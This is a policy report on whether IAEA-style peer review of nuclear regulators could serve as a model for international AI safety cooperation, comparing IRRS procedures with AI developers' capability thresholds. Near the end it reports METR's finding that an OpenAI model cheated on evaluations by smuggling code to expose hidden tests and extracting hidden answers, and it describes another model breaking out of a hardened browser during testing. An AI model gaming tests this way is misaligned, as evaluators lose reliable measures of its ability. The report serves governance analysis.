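# Nuclear soft peer review as a model for international AI safety cooperation

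## What nuclear soft review is, and why it is proposed for AI

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna that has promoted the peaceful use of nuclear technology since 1957. It also publishes safety standards for nuclear plants and the government bodies that regulate them. When a country asks, the IAEA sends a team of foreign experts to compare a regulator or a plant with those standards. The experts are peers who do similar work at home, and their findings carry no penalty. This report uses "soft review" to mean a review by peers against non-binding standards, requested by the host (the state, regulator or company under review). One example is the Integrated Regulatory Review Service, in which regulators from several countries examine another country's regulator.

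Since 2023, politicians, company executives and scholars have proposed the IAEA as a model for governing advanced artificial intelligence. Most of them were thinking of its inspections, which aim to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons. The agency's safety work operates differently, so the usual arguments for and against "an IAEA for AI" apply to it only in part.

### Safeguards and safety

The IAEA calls its weapons-related inspections "safeguards". They check whether a state diverts nuclear material from places such as power stations and laboratories to military use. States accept safeguards through legally binding agreements, according to an introductory IAEA leaflet. In 2024, the IAEA applied them in 190 states.

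The IAEA's founding treaty, its Statute, opened for signature in October 1956 and covers safeguards and safety standards in adjoining, similarly worded clauses. Article III.A.5 lets the agency apply safeguards to projects it supplies or supervises, and to any of a state's other nuclear activities if that state asks. Article III.A.6 lets it set safety standards and provide for their application on much the same terms. Under the 1956 text, a state that took no help from the agency could therefore decline both.

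A later treaty, the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), requires every member state without nuclear weapons to conclude a comprehensive safeguards agreement. Under such an agreement, according to the IAEA's *Legally bound*, the state declares all the nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, and the agency must verify that none of it goes to weapons. Nothing comparable made the safety standards binding.

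The agency has considerable powers to enforce safeguards. Article XII of the Statute gives inspectors access "at all times to all places and data" that they need, and to anyone whose job involves the material in question. If they find a breach, they report it to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors, the group of member states that directs the agency's work. The Board must then call on the state to remedy the breach, and must report it to all members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. If the state still does not comply, the Board can suspend assistance and ask for materials back, and the agency can suspend the state's membership privileges. Soft review has no such enforcement powers. A regulator that invites a team and then ignores its advice breaks no agreement, though it may be embarrassed.

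The two jobs overlap somewhat. Under Article XII, inspectors also check health and safety measures in projects that a state runs with the agency's help. The Statute can therefore make safety measures compulsory, but only for states that have accepted that help.

### The standards and their legal force

Madsen's *Know the IAEA Safety Standards* describes three tiers of standards. At the top, the Safety Fundamentals state the basic objective and principles of protection in language a non-expert can follow. The Safety Requirements set out what a country or operator must do to meet those principles, typically using the word "shall". The Safety Guides use "should" and recommend ways to meet the Requirements. The Board of Governors approves the upper two tiers, while a Guide needs only the endorsement of a lower body, the Commission on Safety Standards. *The IAEA's International Safety Standards*,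 by Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation, reports more than 200 published standards. They cover medical radiation, transport and waste as well as power stations.

The IAEA's safety standards bind the agency in its own operations. They also bind a state in any operation the agency assists, because a state must sign an agreement to apply them before it receives technical assistance or help with a reactor project, according to an IAEA account of its legal work. Otherwise the standards are advice. Tokai University's *IAEA Safety Standards overview* (2025) likewise describes them as non-binding on member states, which may adopt them if they wish. The word "shall" in a Safety Requirement is therefore only a strongly worded recommendation to a country that runs its own reactors without the agency's help.

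The standards still have an effect. Madsen notes that a country which decides to apply them often writes them into its own regulations, which makes them binding on plant operators as domestic law. Britain used them more loosely, as a benchmark when the Office for Nuclear Regulation revised its safety assessment principles. In both cases the decision was national, which fits how the system divides responsibility. The operator has the prime responsibility for safety, the state regulates the operator, and the IAEA offers the state standards to measure against and, if the state wants one, a visit.

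### The counterparts in AI

Applying this model to AI requires an equivalent for each of those roles. The closest equivalent to the operator is the frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, is one. The worry is that these models could become capable enough to threaten public safety, for instance by helping a user make a biological weapon or break into computer systems.

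Several frontier AI developers have published safety frameworks, policies that list the dangerous capabilities they test for and the steps they will take if they find them. Many frameworks set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger protections. Each company writes its own framework and can change it.

On the government side, AI safety institutes, some of which now use other names, test advanced models and study their risks. Several belong to an international network. The institutes usually have no power to license a model or punish a developer, so they resemble nuclear regulators more in expertise than in authority. AI most clearly lacks a standard that all sides accept and that a visiting team could use to assess either a company or an institute.

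### How the proposal arose

The idea of an IAEA for AI owes much of its prominence to OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), posted on 22 May by three of the company's leaders, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. The post predicts that efforts to build systems far more capable than human-level AI will eventually need "something like an IAEA". Every project above some threshold of capability, or of resources such as computing power, would answer to an international authority that could inspect systems, require audits, test for compliance with safety standards, and restrict how widely a developer deploys a system. Projects below the threshold would face no licences or audits of this kind. The post suggests that tracking computing power and energy use might make the scheme workable.

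That list includes safety standards, but the authority would enforce them, so it resembles a safeguards inspector. The post's suggested first steps are closer to soft review. Companies could voluntarily adopt parts of what the authority might one day require, and individual countries could follow. Altman and his colleagues did not say who, if anyone, would review the volunteers.

António Guterres, the United Nations Secretary-General, took up the idea in June 2023. TRT World reported that he was favourable to an AI agency "inspired by" today's IAEA but cautioned that only member states could create one. It is unclear from his reported remarks which of the agency's functions he had in mind. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), nuclear weapons were the obvious comparison at the time, and leading machine-learning scientists signed a letter that set the risk of extinction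 from AI beside pandemics and nuclear war. A year later, a Lawfare article by Wasil on whether the world wants an "IAEA for AI" still introduced the agency mainly as a body that checks compliance with the NPT, although it listed safety standards among the functions that earlier writers had thought worth borrowing.

Two academic papers looked at other aspects of the agency. Law and Ho (2023), in *Can a dual mandate be a model for the global governance of AI?*, asked what AI governance could learn from an organisation that must both promote and control a technology. Cha (2024), in *Towards an international regulatory framework for AI safety*, drew parallels between AI and the IAEA's practices in nuclear safety. The paper's subtitle refers to the IAEA's "nuclear safety regulations", although the agency regulates no country's reactors. Cha's focus on safety matters because most writers had asked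 whether an international body could catch a state or company that was cheating. In nuclear safety, the question is how outsiders can help and judge a host that wants to run its plants well, or at least wants others to believe that it does.

### What the analogy can support

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) is the fullest survey of this literature. It covers 43 English-language articles and policy papers, which Hatz found by searching two academic databases, a preprint server and the web, then checking the reference lists of the works she found. Each work is mainly about AI risk or governance and draws explicitly on the nuclear domain. Hatz excluded works that made no recommendations, barely engaged with a nuclear case or theory, or sought only to extend existing international law to particular uses of AI, such as weapons.

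Hatz sorts them by problem: the early years of a transformative technology, international security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Writers on international institutions often discuss the IAEA and often doubt it, citing its difficulties with enforcement and the trouble of monitoring software. Hatz counts Cha both among those who see functions worth adapting and among those who stress these limits. Writers on domestic regulation, who draw on nuclear power safety along with aviation, medicines and finance, are in her words "quite optimistic". Soft review falls between these two groups because it is an international service that works on domestic regulators and plants. Her survey has little on it, perhaps partly because of her search terms. The examples she gives include "arms control" and "nonproliferation" but nothing on peer review or reactor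 safety.

One work in the survey bears directly on soft review. Ding, as Hatz reports, studied American attempts to share nuclear safety and security technology with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Sharing information about complex technologies took close technical cooperation and considerable trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Peer review of an AI developer would present the same problem, because a useful review depends on knowledge that a rival would also want.

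Across the 43 works the same differences between the two fields keep returning:

- AI is software, whereas nuclear technology is physical.
- It advances at a speed without precedent.
- Private industry leads it, where states controlled early nuclear work.
- Monitoring and verification are much harder.
- There is no agreement about the danger of the kind that followed Hiroshima.

Hatz accepts all of this but argues that the comparison is still useful. The nuclear case gives scholars a vocabulary for strategic problems, which helps even where conditions differ. It also provides warnings. The Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan of 1946, an American proposal for international control of atomic energy, because it saw the plan as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and an AI treaty could fail in the same way. The nuclear case also makes bold proposals easier to discuss, because statesmen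 once took bolder ones seriously. These uses don't require the two fields to be closely alike, and scholars can learn something even from finding that a successful nuclear policy doesn't suit AI.

This is a persuasive defence of studying nuclear history, but it gives less support to copying a nuclear institution, because Hatz grants that directly transferring a policy requires close similarity. Sending peer-review teams to AI developers would be a direct transfer, so any difference between the two fields that affects how a review works counts fully against the proposal.

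Afina and Lewis (2023) stress those differences most strongly in *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, a comment for the London think tank Chatham House. A nuclear weapon needs plutonium, highly enriched uranium or tritium in particular forms, so whoever controls these materials controls the weapon. Inspectors can detect even the tiniest traces of them. AI is general-purpose software, increasingly open to anyone, and has no comparable material to control or detect, so Afina and Lewis argue that IAEA-style verification would fail. They add that nuclear weapons posed a known and quantifiable danger, whereas in June 2023 they saw "no hard scientific evidence" of a catastrophic risk from AI. They also feared that talk of extinction was drawing attention from harms already under way. They preferred staged product approval, like that of the American Food and Drug Administration, together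 with an international body modelled on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change or the International Telecommunication Union.

Backovsky and Bryson disputed this kind of criticism that same summer in an article for CIRSD (2023), a think tank, and Hatz cites work by Baker which argues that verification could become manageable if inspectors concentrated on AI chips. But that exchange is about safeguards. Afina and Lewis never mention the IAEA's safety standards or its peer reviews, and their argument about detectable materials does not apply to either. Soft reviewers come at the host's invitation and do not search for hidden stockpiles, though the host may still limit what they see. The telecommunication union appeals to Afina and Lewis because it revises its standards and regulations regularly, which is much closer to the IAEA's safety work than to its inspections. Their point about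 the hazard does apply fully to soft review, because a team cannot review against a standard until someone has decided what the standard is meant to prevent.

### Four differences

Verification matters less once the host consents, and four differences remain that could stop soft review from working for AI.

Private companies build frontier AI. Companies also own many nuclear plants, but each plant operates under a state regulator, and the state can ask the IAEA for a review. A frontier AI developer may have no licensing authority above it, so it is unclear who could invite a review and what would persuade a reluctant company to invite one.

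The capabilities of AI models change within months. A reactor runs for decades, so a finding about it is still worth checking when a follow-up team arrives years later. In that time, an AI developer may have replaced the model that was reviewed several times, along with the policy that governed it.

Reviewers can visit a nuclear plant and watch the people who run the reactor, but an AI model has no fixed site because it is a set of files that can run in several data centres at once. The evidence about its safety is in test records, access logs and decisions by staff who may work in different countries.

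People also disagree about which hazards AI standards should address. The IAEA's standards deal with ionizing radiation, which instruments can measure. For AI, OpenAI said in its post that an international agency should focus on existential risk, while Afina and Lewis gave priority to the harm that AI already does to ethnic minorities and other vulnerable groups. A developer could pass a review written for one of these purposes and fail one written for the other.

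## The IAEA's review of national regulators, step by step

In an Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) mission, the IAEA's visiting team examines a country's laws, government departments and regulators, not its plants. The agency started the service in 2006 to replace several overlapping reviews and had completed 149 missions by the end of 2024, according to its web page on the service.

The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Guidelines* (2018) set out the procedure. They replaced a 2013 edition and still appear to be in force, since the section numbers on the web page match theirs. The October 2010 review of the United States is a good example because American officials later wrote a detailed account of the review and what happened to its findings. It followed earlier rules but went through the same stages.

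### Request and scope

A government starts the process by sending the IAEA a formal request, usually two to three years before the mission. The agency sometimes suggests that a country request a mission, and may attach a draft proposal.

A full mission has ten modules. They cover the government's duties, international cooperation, the regulator's responsibilities, its internal management, its five main processes (licensing, safety assessment, inspection, enforcement and writing regulations) and its role in emergencies. Every national body with regulatory duties takes part. The main standard for the review is GSR Part 1, a Safety Requirements document with 36 numbered requirements: 13 for governments, 21 for regulators and two on international cooperation.

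The host may ask to leave out particular agencies or types of facility, and the IAEA then offers a mission of limited scope. The American review of 2010 covered nuclear power plants but not research reactors, fuel factories, waste, transport or medical uses of radiation. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had thought a full review too burdensome, as the head of its staff explained to the commissioners in *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission Scoping Results and Recommendation* (Gavrilas, 2024). Iran asked for an even narrower mission, held in early 2010, which covered only the regulation of Bushehr, the country's first nuclear power plant. The plant was not yet operating, according to Iran Watch's *International Experts Conclude IAEA Peer Review of Iran's Safety Regulation of Bushehr* (2010).

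The host does not have to be a state. In 2023 the IAEA's Director General, Rafael Grossi, requested a mission to the agency itself, which has to follow its own radiation safety standards. Ten senior regulators from ten countries carried it out in autumn 2024, as reported in World Nuclear News' *IAEA is subject of an IRRS review mission for first time*. Grossi said the agency was leading by example. The reviewers examined the independent regulator that the IAEA employs to oversee its own work with radiation.

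### The host assesses itself

The host spends most of the preparation time on a self-assessment. The IAEA supplies software with a set of questions for each module, based on the relevant safety standards. Some questions are about whether a rule exists, and others are about whether anyone applies it. The work may take nine months or longer.

Some answers are simple descriptions. The NRC's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission to the United States* quotes the requirement that a regulator organise itself and its resources in proportion to the radiation risks, then describes the NRC's five-member Commission and the regional offices that carry out inspections.

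After answering the questions, the host analyses the results, lists its shortcomings and drafts an initial action plan, with dates and the names of those responsible. The team leader and an IAEA coordinator visit six to nine months before the mission to check progress and agree terms of reference. The host must send the self-assessment, the action plan and supporting documents at least two months before the mission, with the essential parts in English. If the material is too poor to review, the IAEA can postpone the mission. This is one of the few points at which the agency can refuse a host, and it treats postponement as a last resort.

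The IAEA describes the mission as a peer verification of the host's findings about itself, so a weak self-assessment weakens everything that follows. The self-assessment is also expensive. When the NRC compared options for another American review, Gavrilas reported that the preparatory work accounted for the biggest difference in cost between them. The staff still considered the exercise resource-intensive, even though the IAEA had by then cut the number of questions by 75 per cent. Nearly all the foreign regulators that the NRC asked about their repeat missions said the later mission took at least as much effort as the first. Several had to update their old answers heavily before reusing them, because the questions, the IAEA standards or their own national rules had changed.

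### The reviewers

The standard team has 12 members for a country with no nuclear power plants, 16 for one with fewer than five reactors and 21 for a larger programme. A senior regulator from another country leads it. Most of the reviewers are also on loan from national regulators, while IAEA staff coordinate the mission and correct misreadings of the standards. The agency selects the team in consultation with the host and must avoid conflicts of interest. Nobody from the host country may serve. Ideally, at least half the reviewers have already taken part in an IRRS mission, either as reviewers or as hosts.

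Jukka Laaksonen of Finland led the 2010 review of the United States, with Kunihisa Soda of Japan as his deputy (IAEA, *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Mission to the United States of America*, 2010). The team had 20 experts from 14 countries (IAEA, *Safety Experts Review U.S. Nuclear Safety Regulations*, 2010). The host pays the team's travel costs.

Each reviewer is responsible for part of the review and reads the host's material before travelling. At least two weeks before the mission, the reviewers send their first impressions to the team leader, who still has time to change the programme if something needs a closer look.

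### Two weeks in the host country

A mission lasts between 9 and 15 days. At the opening meeting, the team leader tells the host's senior managers that this is a peer review, not an inspection or audit. The reviewers then gather evidence by reading, interviewing and watching.

The reviewers read the regulator's internal documents and examples of its work. They interview its staff, officials in other departments, outside technical advisers and people from the companies it regulates. The IAEA wants these interviews to be an exchange of professional views, but the reviewers also use them to check what the host has written. Finally, they watch the regulator's staff at work, for example in a management meeting or a training session. This helps them see how staff apply written procedures.

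Part of the review takes place at power stations, hospitals or waste sites, where the reviewers watch the national inspectors at work. They look at the inspectors' skills and resources, how well they do the job and how they get on with the operator. Under the IAEA guidelines, site staff must know beforehand that the team is not reviewing them or their facility. The reviewers also interview the site's senior manager about the regulator, and prefer to talk to operators without the regulator in the room.

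The 2010 team visited one of the NRC's regional offices and two nuclear power stations, Limerick and Salem. If a reviewer had noticed a faulty pump at Salem, the mission would have examined whether the NRC's inspectors knew about it and what they had done in response. A separate IAEA service, the Operational Safety Review Team (OSART), reviews how plants are run.

The reviewers meet at the end of each day to compare what they have learned, and the host's liaison officer normally sits in, so the host hears of likely findings as they take shape. Senior people on both sides also discuss broader policy questions, most of which the host proposes. In the standard programme, the team finishes its site visits within four days and drafts the report over the first weekend. The host receives the draft on the second Tuesday and returns written comments by noon on Wednesday. The closing meeting is on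 Friday.

### Recommendations, suggestions and good practices

The report presents each finding in a box with three fields: what the reviewers observed, the passage in the IAEA standards on which the finding rests, and a recommendation, suggestion or good practice.

A recommendation means that the host falls short of a Safety Requirement because an arrangement is missing, incomplete or poorly carried out. The team must make one for every such shortfall it identifies, and each recommendation must name the body that should act, in a form such as "the regulatory body should".

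Reviewers make a suggestion when they see a possible improvement that the host does not need in order to meet the Requirements. A suggestion can be based on a Requirement or on one of the more detailed Safety Guides, and it uses the milder wording "should consider". Reviewers often use suggestions to propose a different way of working to the regulator's managers.

A good practice is an arrangement that is clearly better than those generally found elsewhere and that other regulators might copy. It too must be based on the standards. Reviewers mention notable work that falls below this level in the text of their report, and the IAEA now calls it a "good performance".

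The IAEA accepts a host country's approach, even an unusual one, if it is compatible with IAEA standards. For a future mission, NRC staff planned a set of papers explaining where American rules differ from the IAEA's and how they achieve the same purpose.

The 2010 team gave the United States 2 recommendations, 20 suggestions and 25 good practices. Both recommendations concerned how the NRC documented and reviewed its management system. Britain received 24 recommendations and 19 suggestions from its first full-scope mission, in October 2019.

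These totals do not show that British regulation was worse. The American review covered power plants and mainly one regulator, whereas the British one also covered waste, transport and medical uses of radiation, and involved more than a dozen public bodies. The IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service (IRRS) Follow-up Mission to the United Kingdom* (2024) warns on an opening page against comparing such numbers between countries. An AI body that published similar reports would probably need the same warning, because journalists and competing companies would be tempted to turn the counts into rankings.

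### Control of the report

The host has some influence on the report while the team is writing it. Reviewers share their provisional findings with the host as early as they can and discuss the draft with its staff, but the team decides the conclusions. After the mission, the host can correct factual errors but cannot reopen the recommendations and suggestions. The IAEA aims to issue the final version within two months of receiving these corrections.

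The host identifies confidential material before the mission, the reviewers work under confidentiality agreements, and the IAEA coordinator decides whether any part of the report belongs in a confidential annex. The host can also exclude a sensitive subject from the review, as Gavrilas expected the NRC to do with some matters involving weapons-grade material.

The final report goes at first only to the host, the team and the IAEA staff concerned. For 90 days the host alone decides who else may see it. After that the IAEA publishes it, unless the host has asked for it to stay restricted. Even if a report stays restricted, the public normally learns that the review took place, because the IAEA issues a press release after the closing meeting. The American and British reports are both public.

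### How findings are closed

The host now revises its action plan to reflect the report. It alone decides whether to carry out the plan. When the NRC received the final report on the United States, it announced that it would review the recommendations and suggestions and then decide what action to take.

A smaller team returns after two to four years. The IAEA treats this follow-up as an integral part of the process, but the government normally has to request it, as it did the first mission. An earlier visit would leave the host little time to make progress, and the IAEA believes a later one may be less effective. The team judges progress against the standards that applied at the first mission, even if the IAEA has since revised them.

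Every recommendation and suggestion then gets one of three results:

- It remains open.
- The team closes it because the host has made progress and the team is confident that it will finish in due time.
- The team closes it outright.

A closed finding may therefore still have work outstanding.

Five experts carried out the American follow-up in 2014. They closed one of the two recommendations and 19 of the 20 suggestions, and added one new suggestion and one good practice. They also looked at whether the NRC had responded promptly and effectively to the Fukushima Daiichi accident (IAEA, 2014). The remaining recommendation was to diagram the NRC's processes to help it review its management system as a whole. By its own account, the NRC completed that work in June 2018, nearly eight years after the original mission and two years after the United States had sent the IAEA its final update.

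The British government asked for a follow-up in May 2021, and seven regulators from seven countries came in January 2024, a little over four years after the full-scope mission. The British authorities had assessed their own progress beforehand and supplied evidence. The team checked this evidence, asked for more, and interviewed managers and staff. It closed 19 of the 24 recommendations and 10 of the 19 suggestions, about two-thirds of the total.

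Some of the progress was concrete. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which regulates workplace safety, had begun to require a safety assessment before consenting to work with high-risk radiation sources. The government had also set up a group of senior officials to coordinate all the departments and regulators responsible for radiological safety.

However, the IAEA team also made four new recommendations and two new suggestions. It found that the HSE and Healthcare Improvement Scotland had been unable to recruit and keep enough specialists and inspectors, which had reduced their ability to do their jobs. A follow-up can uncover new problems, including ones that a regulator cannot solve without more money from its government.

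### Repeat reviews

The IAEA recommends a new mission every ten years, with a follow-up in between, but leaves the decision to the host. However, an EU directive requires member states to undergo a peer review every ten years. The IRRS has become their preferred way to do so, according to NucNet's *The Key Role of the IAEA's Integrated Regulatory Review Service*. Lithuania, for example, hosted missions in 2016 and 2020 and has since completed another, as Nuclear Engineering International reported.

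The United States has no such obligation. In 2024 Gavrilas gave the commissioners a choice between a full review, two versions of a reactor review, a review of radioactive materials only, and no review. She listed benefits including independent advice, training for new staff, public confidence and American leadership abroad. She weighed these against the cost, the delay to other work and the burden on state governments, many of which regulate radioactive materials themselves. A board representing those states advised against taking part. Gavrilas recommended the materials review. She thought the NRC had so many applications from the nuclear industry to process that diverting staff to a reactor review in the next few years could be an unacceptable risk to its reputation.

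The commissioners agreed. Crowell wrote in his vote, *SECY-24-0076*, that he also saw much to gain from a full review. Safford (2025) recorded the decision in *Staff Requirements* in November 2025 and told the staff to wait three years before sending the IAEA a request. With the usual notice, the team would arrive in late 2030 at the earliest, about twenty years after the first mission, and would not look at operating reactors.

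NRC staff had also considered a review of new technologies, such as small reactors and advanced fuels. The IAEA said it could not support one because IRRS missions cover types of facility and activity, not selected technologies. The staff proposed leaving advanced reactors and fusion out of every option, partly because the IAEA had no standards specific to them. Soft review was therefore least available for the newest technology, which is a bad sign for applying it to AI.

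### Eight features

AI schemes that claim to follow the nuclear model can be checked against eight features of this procedure. Each feature comes from a stage of the review described above, though the list is not the IAEA's own.

1. Shared written standard. The IAEA accepts that there is no absolute measure of how good a regulatory system is. A text that governments have already agreed gives reviewers from different countries a common basis for judgement, and gives the host something to appeal to if it thinks a reviewer is merely promoting the methods used at home.
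2. Invitation. A host that has asked for a review has a reason to open its files and let its staff speak freely. The drawback is that it also controls the timing and much of the scope.
3. Self-assessment. Twenty visitors could not learn how a national regulator works in two weeks without it. It also rewards honesty, because the report gives the host credit for problems that it had already found and planned to fix.
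4. Reviewers from peer bodies. People who do the same job can tell whether a procedure would work in practice, and their advice carries weight with colleagues. They also take ideas home. Since their own regulator may be the next host, they have reason to be fair, though perhaps also to be gentle.
5. Access to papers, people and work. Documents show what should happen, while interviews and observation help to show what does happen. A review based on documents alone would mostly test how well the host writes.
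6. Graded findings tied to a clause. The grade separates a failure to meet the standard from a useful idea. The reference to a clause lets the host, and later the public, check the reviewers' reasoning.
7. Action plan with follow-up. The plan makes a named body responsible for each improvement. The prospect of a return visit gives that body a deadline, which matters because there is no penalty for missing it.
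8. Publication. Parliaments, journalists and other regulators can put pressure on a host only if they know what the reviewers found. Publication also spreads good practices to countries that took no part.

The features support one another. Publishing the findings, for example, would achieve little if they were too vague for anyone to tell whether the host had acted on them. An AI scheme might be able to replace one of these features, but only with something that serves the same purpose.

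### Evidence of results

There is good evidence that hosts act on reviewers' advice. According to the IAEA, follow-up missions from 2018 to 2022 examined 669 recommendations and suggestions and closed just under 85 per cent of them. The rate for individual countries ranged from 50 to 98 per cent. Many of the open findings concerned national laws, long-term policy, or regulators' funding and staffing, which are largely up to governments and parliaments.

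It is much harder to show that the reviews prevent accidents. Serious nuclear accidents are so rare that comparing a country's record before and after a mission reveals very little. Countries also volunteer for review, and those that do may already have a capable regulator or have already decided on reforms, in which case some of the improvements would have happened anyway. The closure figures come from the IAEA, which runs the reviews, and cover only countries that agreed to a second visit. They measure whether hosts followed the reviewers' advice, not whether the advice was right or whether reviewers missed something more important.

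Japan hosted an IRRS mission in 2007, less than four years before the Fukushima Daiichi accident of March 2011. A country can therefore host a review and still have a catastrophic accident, though one case does not prove that the reviews are useless.

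## Hazard thresholds that differ between AI developers

An IRRS recommendation has to cite a Safety Requirement. But reviewers who thought an AI developer had released a dangerous model would have no such text to cite, so they could offer only an opinion, which the developer could dispute.

Writing the missing requirements would take an agreed way to define and measure a danger, so that reviewers in different places can reach comparable verdicts. The developers' capability thresholds do not provide this, because each company chose its own wording and tests and decides for itself whether a model has crossed a threshold.

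### What nuclear safety could measure

Nuclear safety had a physical quantity to build on, radiation dose, which is measured in sieverts. It weights the energy that radiation deposits in the body by the type of radiation and the organs it reaches. Since 1955, a UN scientific committee has reviewed the evidence on radiation's health effects. The International Commission on Radiological Protection, an independent body of specialists, uses that evidence to recommend limits, and the IAEA writes them into its Safety Requirements. The IAEA limit for workers is an average of 20 millisieverts a year over five years, and the limit for the public is normally 1 millisievert a year.

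In 1990 the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency introduced the International Nuclear Event Scale (INES), which tells the public how serious an event was. Levels 1 to 3 are incidents and levels 4 to 7 are accidents, with each level roughly ten times as severe as the one below. National officials rate events by harm to people and the environment, damage to the barriers inside a plant, and loss of "defence in depth", the layers of protection that should stop a fault from becoming an accident. Some criteria are numerical, such as the rule that a dose above 10 millisieverts to a member of the public puts an event at Level 2 or higher.

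An event can receive a rating even if no radiation escapes. In 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor vessel's steel lid. Nobody was hurt, but American officials rated the event Level 3, the highest level possible for a loss of defence in depth alone.

Both measures have their critics. At doses below about 100 millisieverts, any extra cancers are too few to detect against the normal rate, so scientists disagree about the risk. Most regulators assume that the risk is proportional to the dose, however small. Opponents think this exaggerates the danger and makes nuclear power needlessly expensive, and in May 2025 President Trump ordered the NRC to reconsider the assumption. INES ratings depend on the judgement of the country where the event happened. Japanese officials first rated Fukushima Daiichi at Level 4, then at Level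 5, and a month after the accident at Level 7, the same rating as Chernobyl, which released several times as much radioactivity.

Both sides in these disputes still use the same units, so a reviewer who thinks a dose limit is too strict can check whether a plant exceeded it.

IRRS teams rarely need a dose figure themselves, because most of the requirements they apply concern a regulator's powers, staff and procedures. But governments had agreed on the purpose of those procedures long before the first team arrived.

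### How three developers define the same dangers

OpenAI's safety framework has two levels, High and Critical. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in a forthcoming model, Astra. On 1 September it decided that Astra had reached that level, the first of its models to do so. Two days later it released the model as GPT-6 Astra.

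OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gives two conditions for the Critical cyber level, either of which is enough. The first is that a model can, without human intervention, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems and write working exploits for them. The second is that it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets from start to finish when given only a general goal.

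Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 and CB-2. Google DeepMind sets "critical capability levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm if the company took no precautions. The table paraphrases the definitions in Anthropic's February 2026 policy and Google DeepMind's September 2025 policy, alongside OpenAI's.

| Danger | Developer and level | What the model can do |
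|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological weapons | OpenAI, High | Give a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in making a known threat |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic, CB-1 | Significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use known weapons that could cause a catastrophe |
| Chemical and biological weapons | Anthropic, CB-2 | Significantly help a more capable group, such as a moderately funded team with experts, to make novel weapons that could do far more damage than past catastrophes |
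| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help groups with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |
| Cyber attack | OpenAI, Critical | Meet either of the two conditions above |
| Cyber attack | Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Help with high-impact attacks enough to add expected harm on a severe scale |

Anthropic tests its models' hacking ability, but its February policy set no formal cyber threshold, so its row for that danger would be empty.

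OpenAI's High level and Anthropic's CB-1 look similar enough that a reviewer could probably treat them as one threshold. The others match less well. On a literal reading, a model that helps a modestly funded group of trained biologists make a known pathogen could reach Google DeepMind's level but still fall short of CB-1, which is about people with basic training, and CB-2, which is about novel weapons. For cyber attacks, OpenAI's definition concerns what a model can do on its own, while Google DeepMind's concerns how much extra harm people would do with the model's help. To apply Google DeepMind's definition, an assessor has to test the model and also estimate how many attackers there are and how good the defences are.

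All three companies judge their own models. OpenAI judged Astra using automated tests and expert assessments. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a public test of writing attacks on known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training, so it built a new version of the test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, a piece of browser software. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In the expert assessments, it broke out of a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system, starting from an ordinary user account.

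This is strong evidence of hacking skill. The definition gives no number for "many" critical systems, so whether a browser and an operating system are enough is a matter of judgement. OpenAI chose the stricter reading even though it meant more work and delay for the company, which makes the verdict more credible. Another company with the same results and the same definition could have stopped at High, and a visiting reviewer could not have cited any clause to correct it.

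Reviewers would also have to agree on which version of a model to measure. OpenAI's published results for Astra come from the less restricted version it intends for approved security specialists, not the one ordinary customers use.

### One model, three measurements

Results can diverge widely even when one organisation does all the testing. METR (2026), a Californian non-profit that evaluates AI models, tested an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June. METR's main measure is the "50 per cent time horizon", an estimate of the length of task that a model completes half the time. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* explains that METR sets a model more than 100 coding tasks, which would take a person from a few minutes to a whole day. A horizon of two hours means that the model succeeds at about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

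Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same set-up. METR counts exploiting bugs in the test environment and using methods the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to smuggle in code that exposed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR therefore calculated the horizon in three ways:

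| How METR treated cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its normal method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | None given; beyond the range the tasks can reliably measure |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, although all three come from the same model and the same attempts. If governments had agreed that models with a horizon above 50 hours needed stronger protections, Sol would have been well below or far above that threshold, depending on a scoring rule that few governments would have thought to specify.

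Treating cheating as failure makes sense if the aim is to measure how much honest work a model can do. Someone worried about hacking might prefer to count it as success, since breaking into the test environment demonstrates that skill. Leaving the attempts out avoids choosing between the two, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative, which explains the very wide confidence interval.

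A standard could solve part of the problem by naming one method for scoring cheating, and METR's normal method is an obvious choice. Transformer reported that, by this method, Sol was roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind its Claude Mythos. But METR believes that a model's rate of cheating also depends on the prompts and the exact wording of the instructions, so two laboratories that scored cheating identically could still get different results.

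METR did not regard any of the three numbers as robust. It still concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research tasks, and that it did not reach OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement. METR based these conclusions on the long-term trend and on other test results that OpenAI had supplied. This is fairly close to an IRRS finding, because outsiders compared a host with a written threshold. However, OpenAI had written the threshold itself and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on its confidential information. METR did not change its conclusions after OpenAI's review, but it warned readers not to mistake the exercise for formal oversight.

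### The same test for every developer
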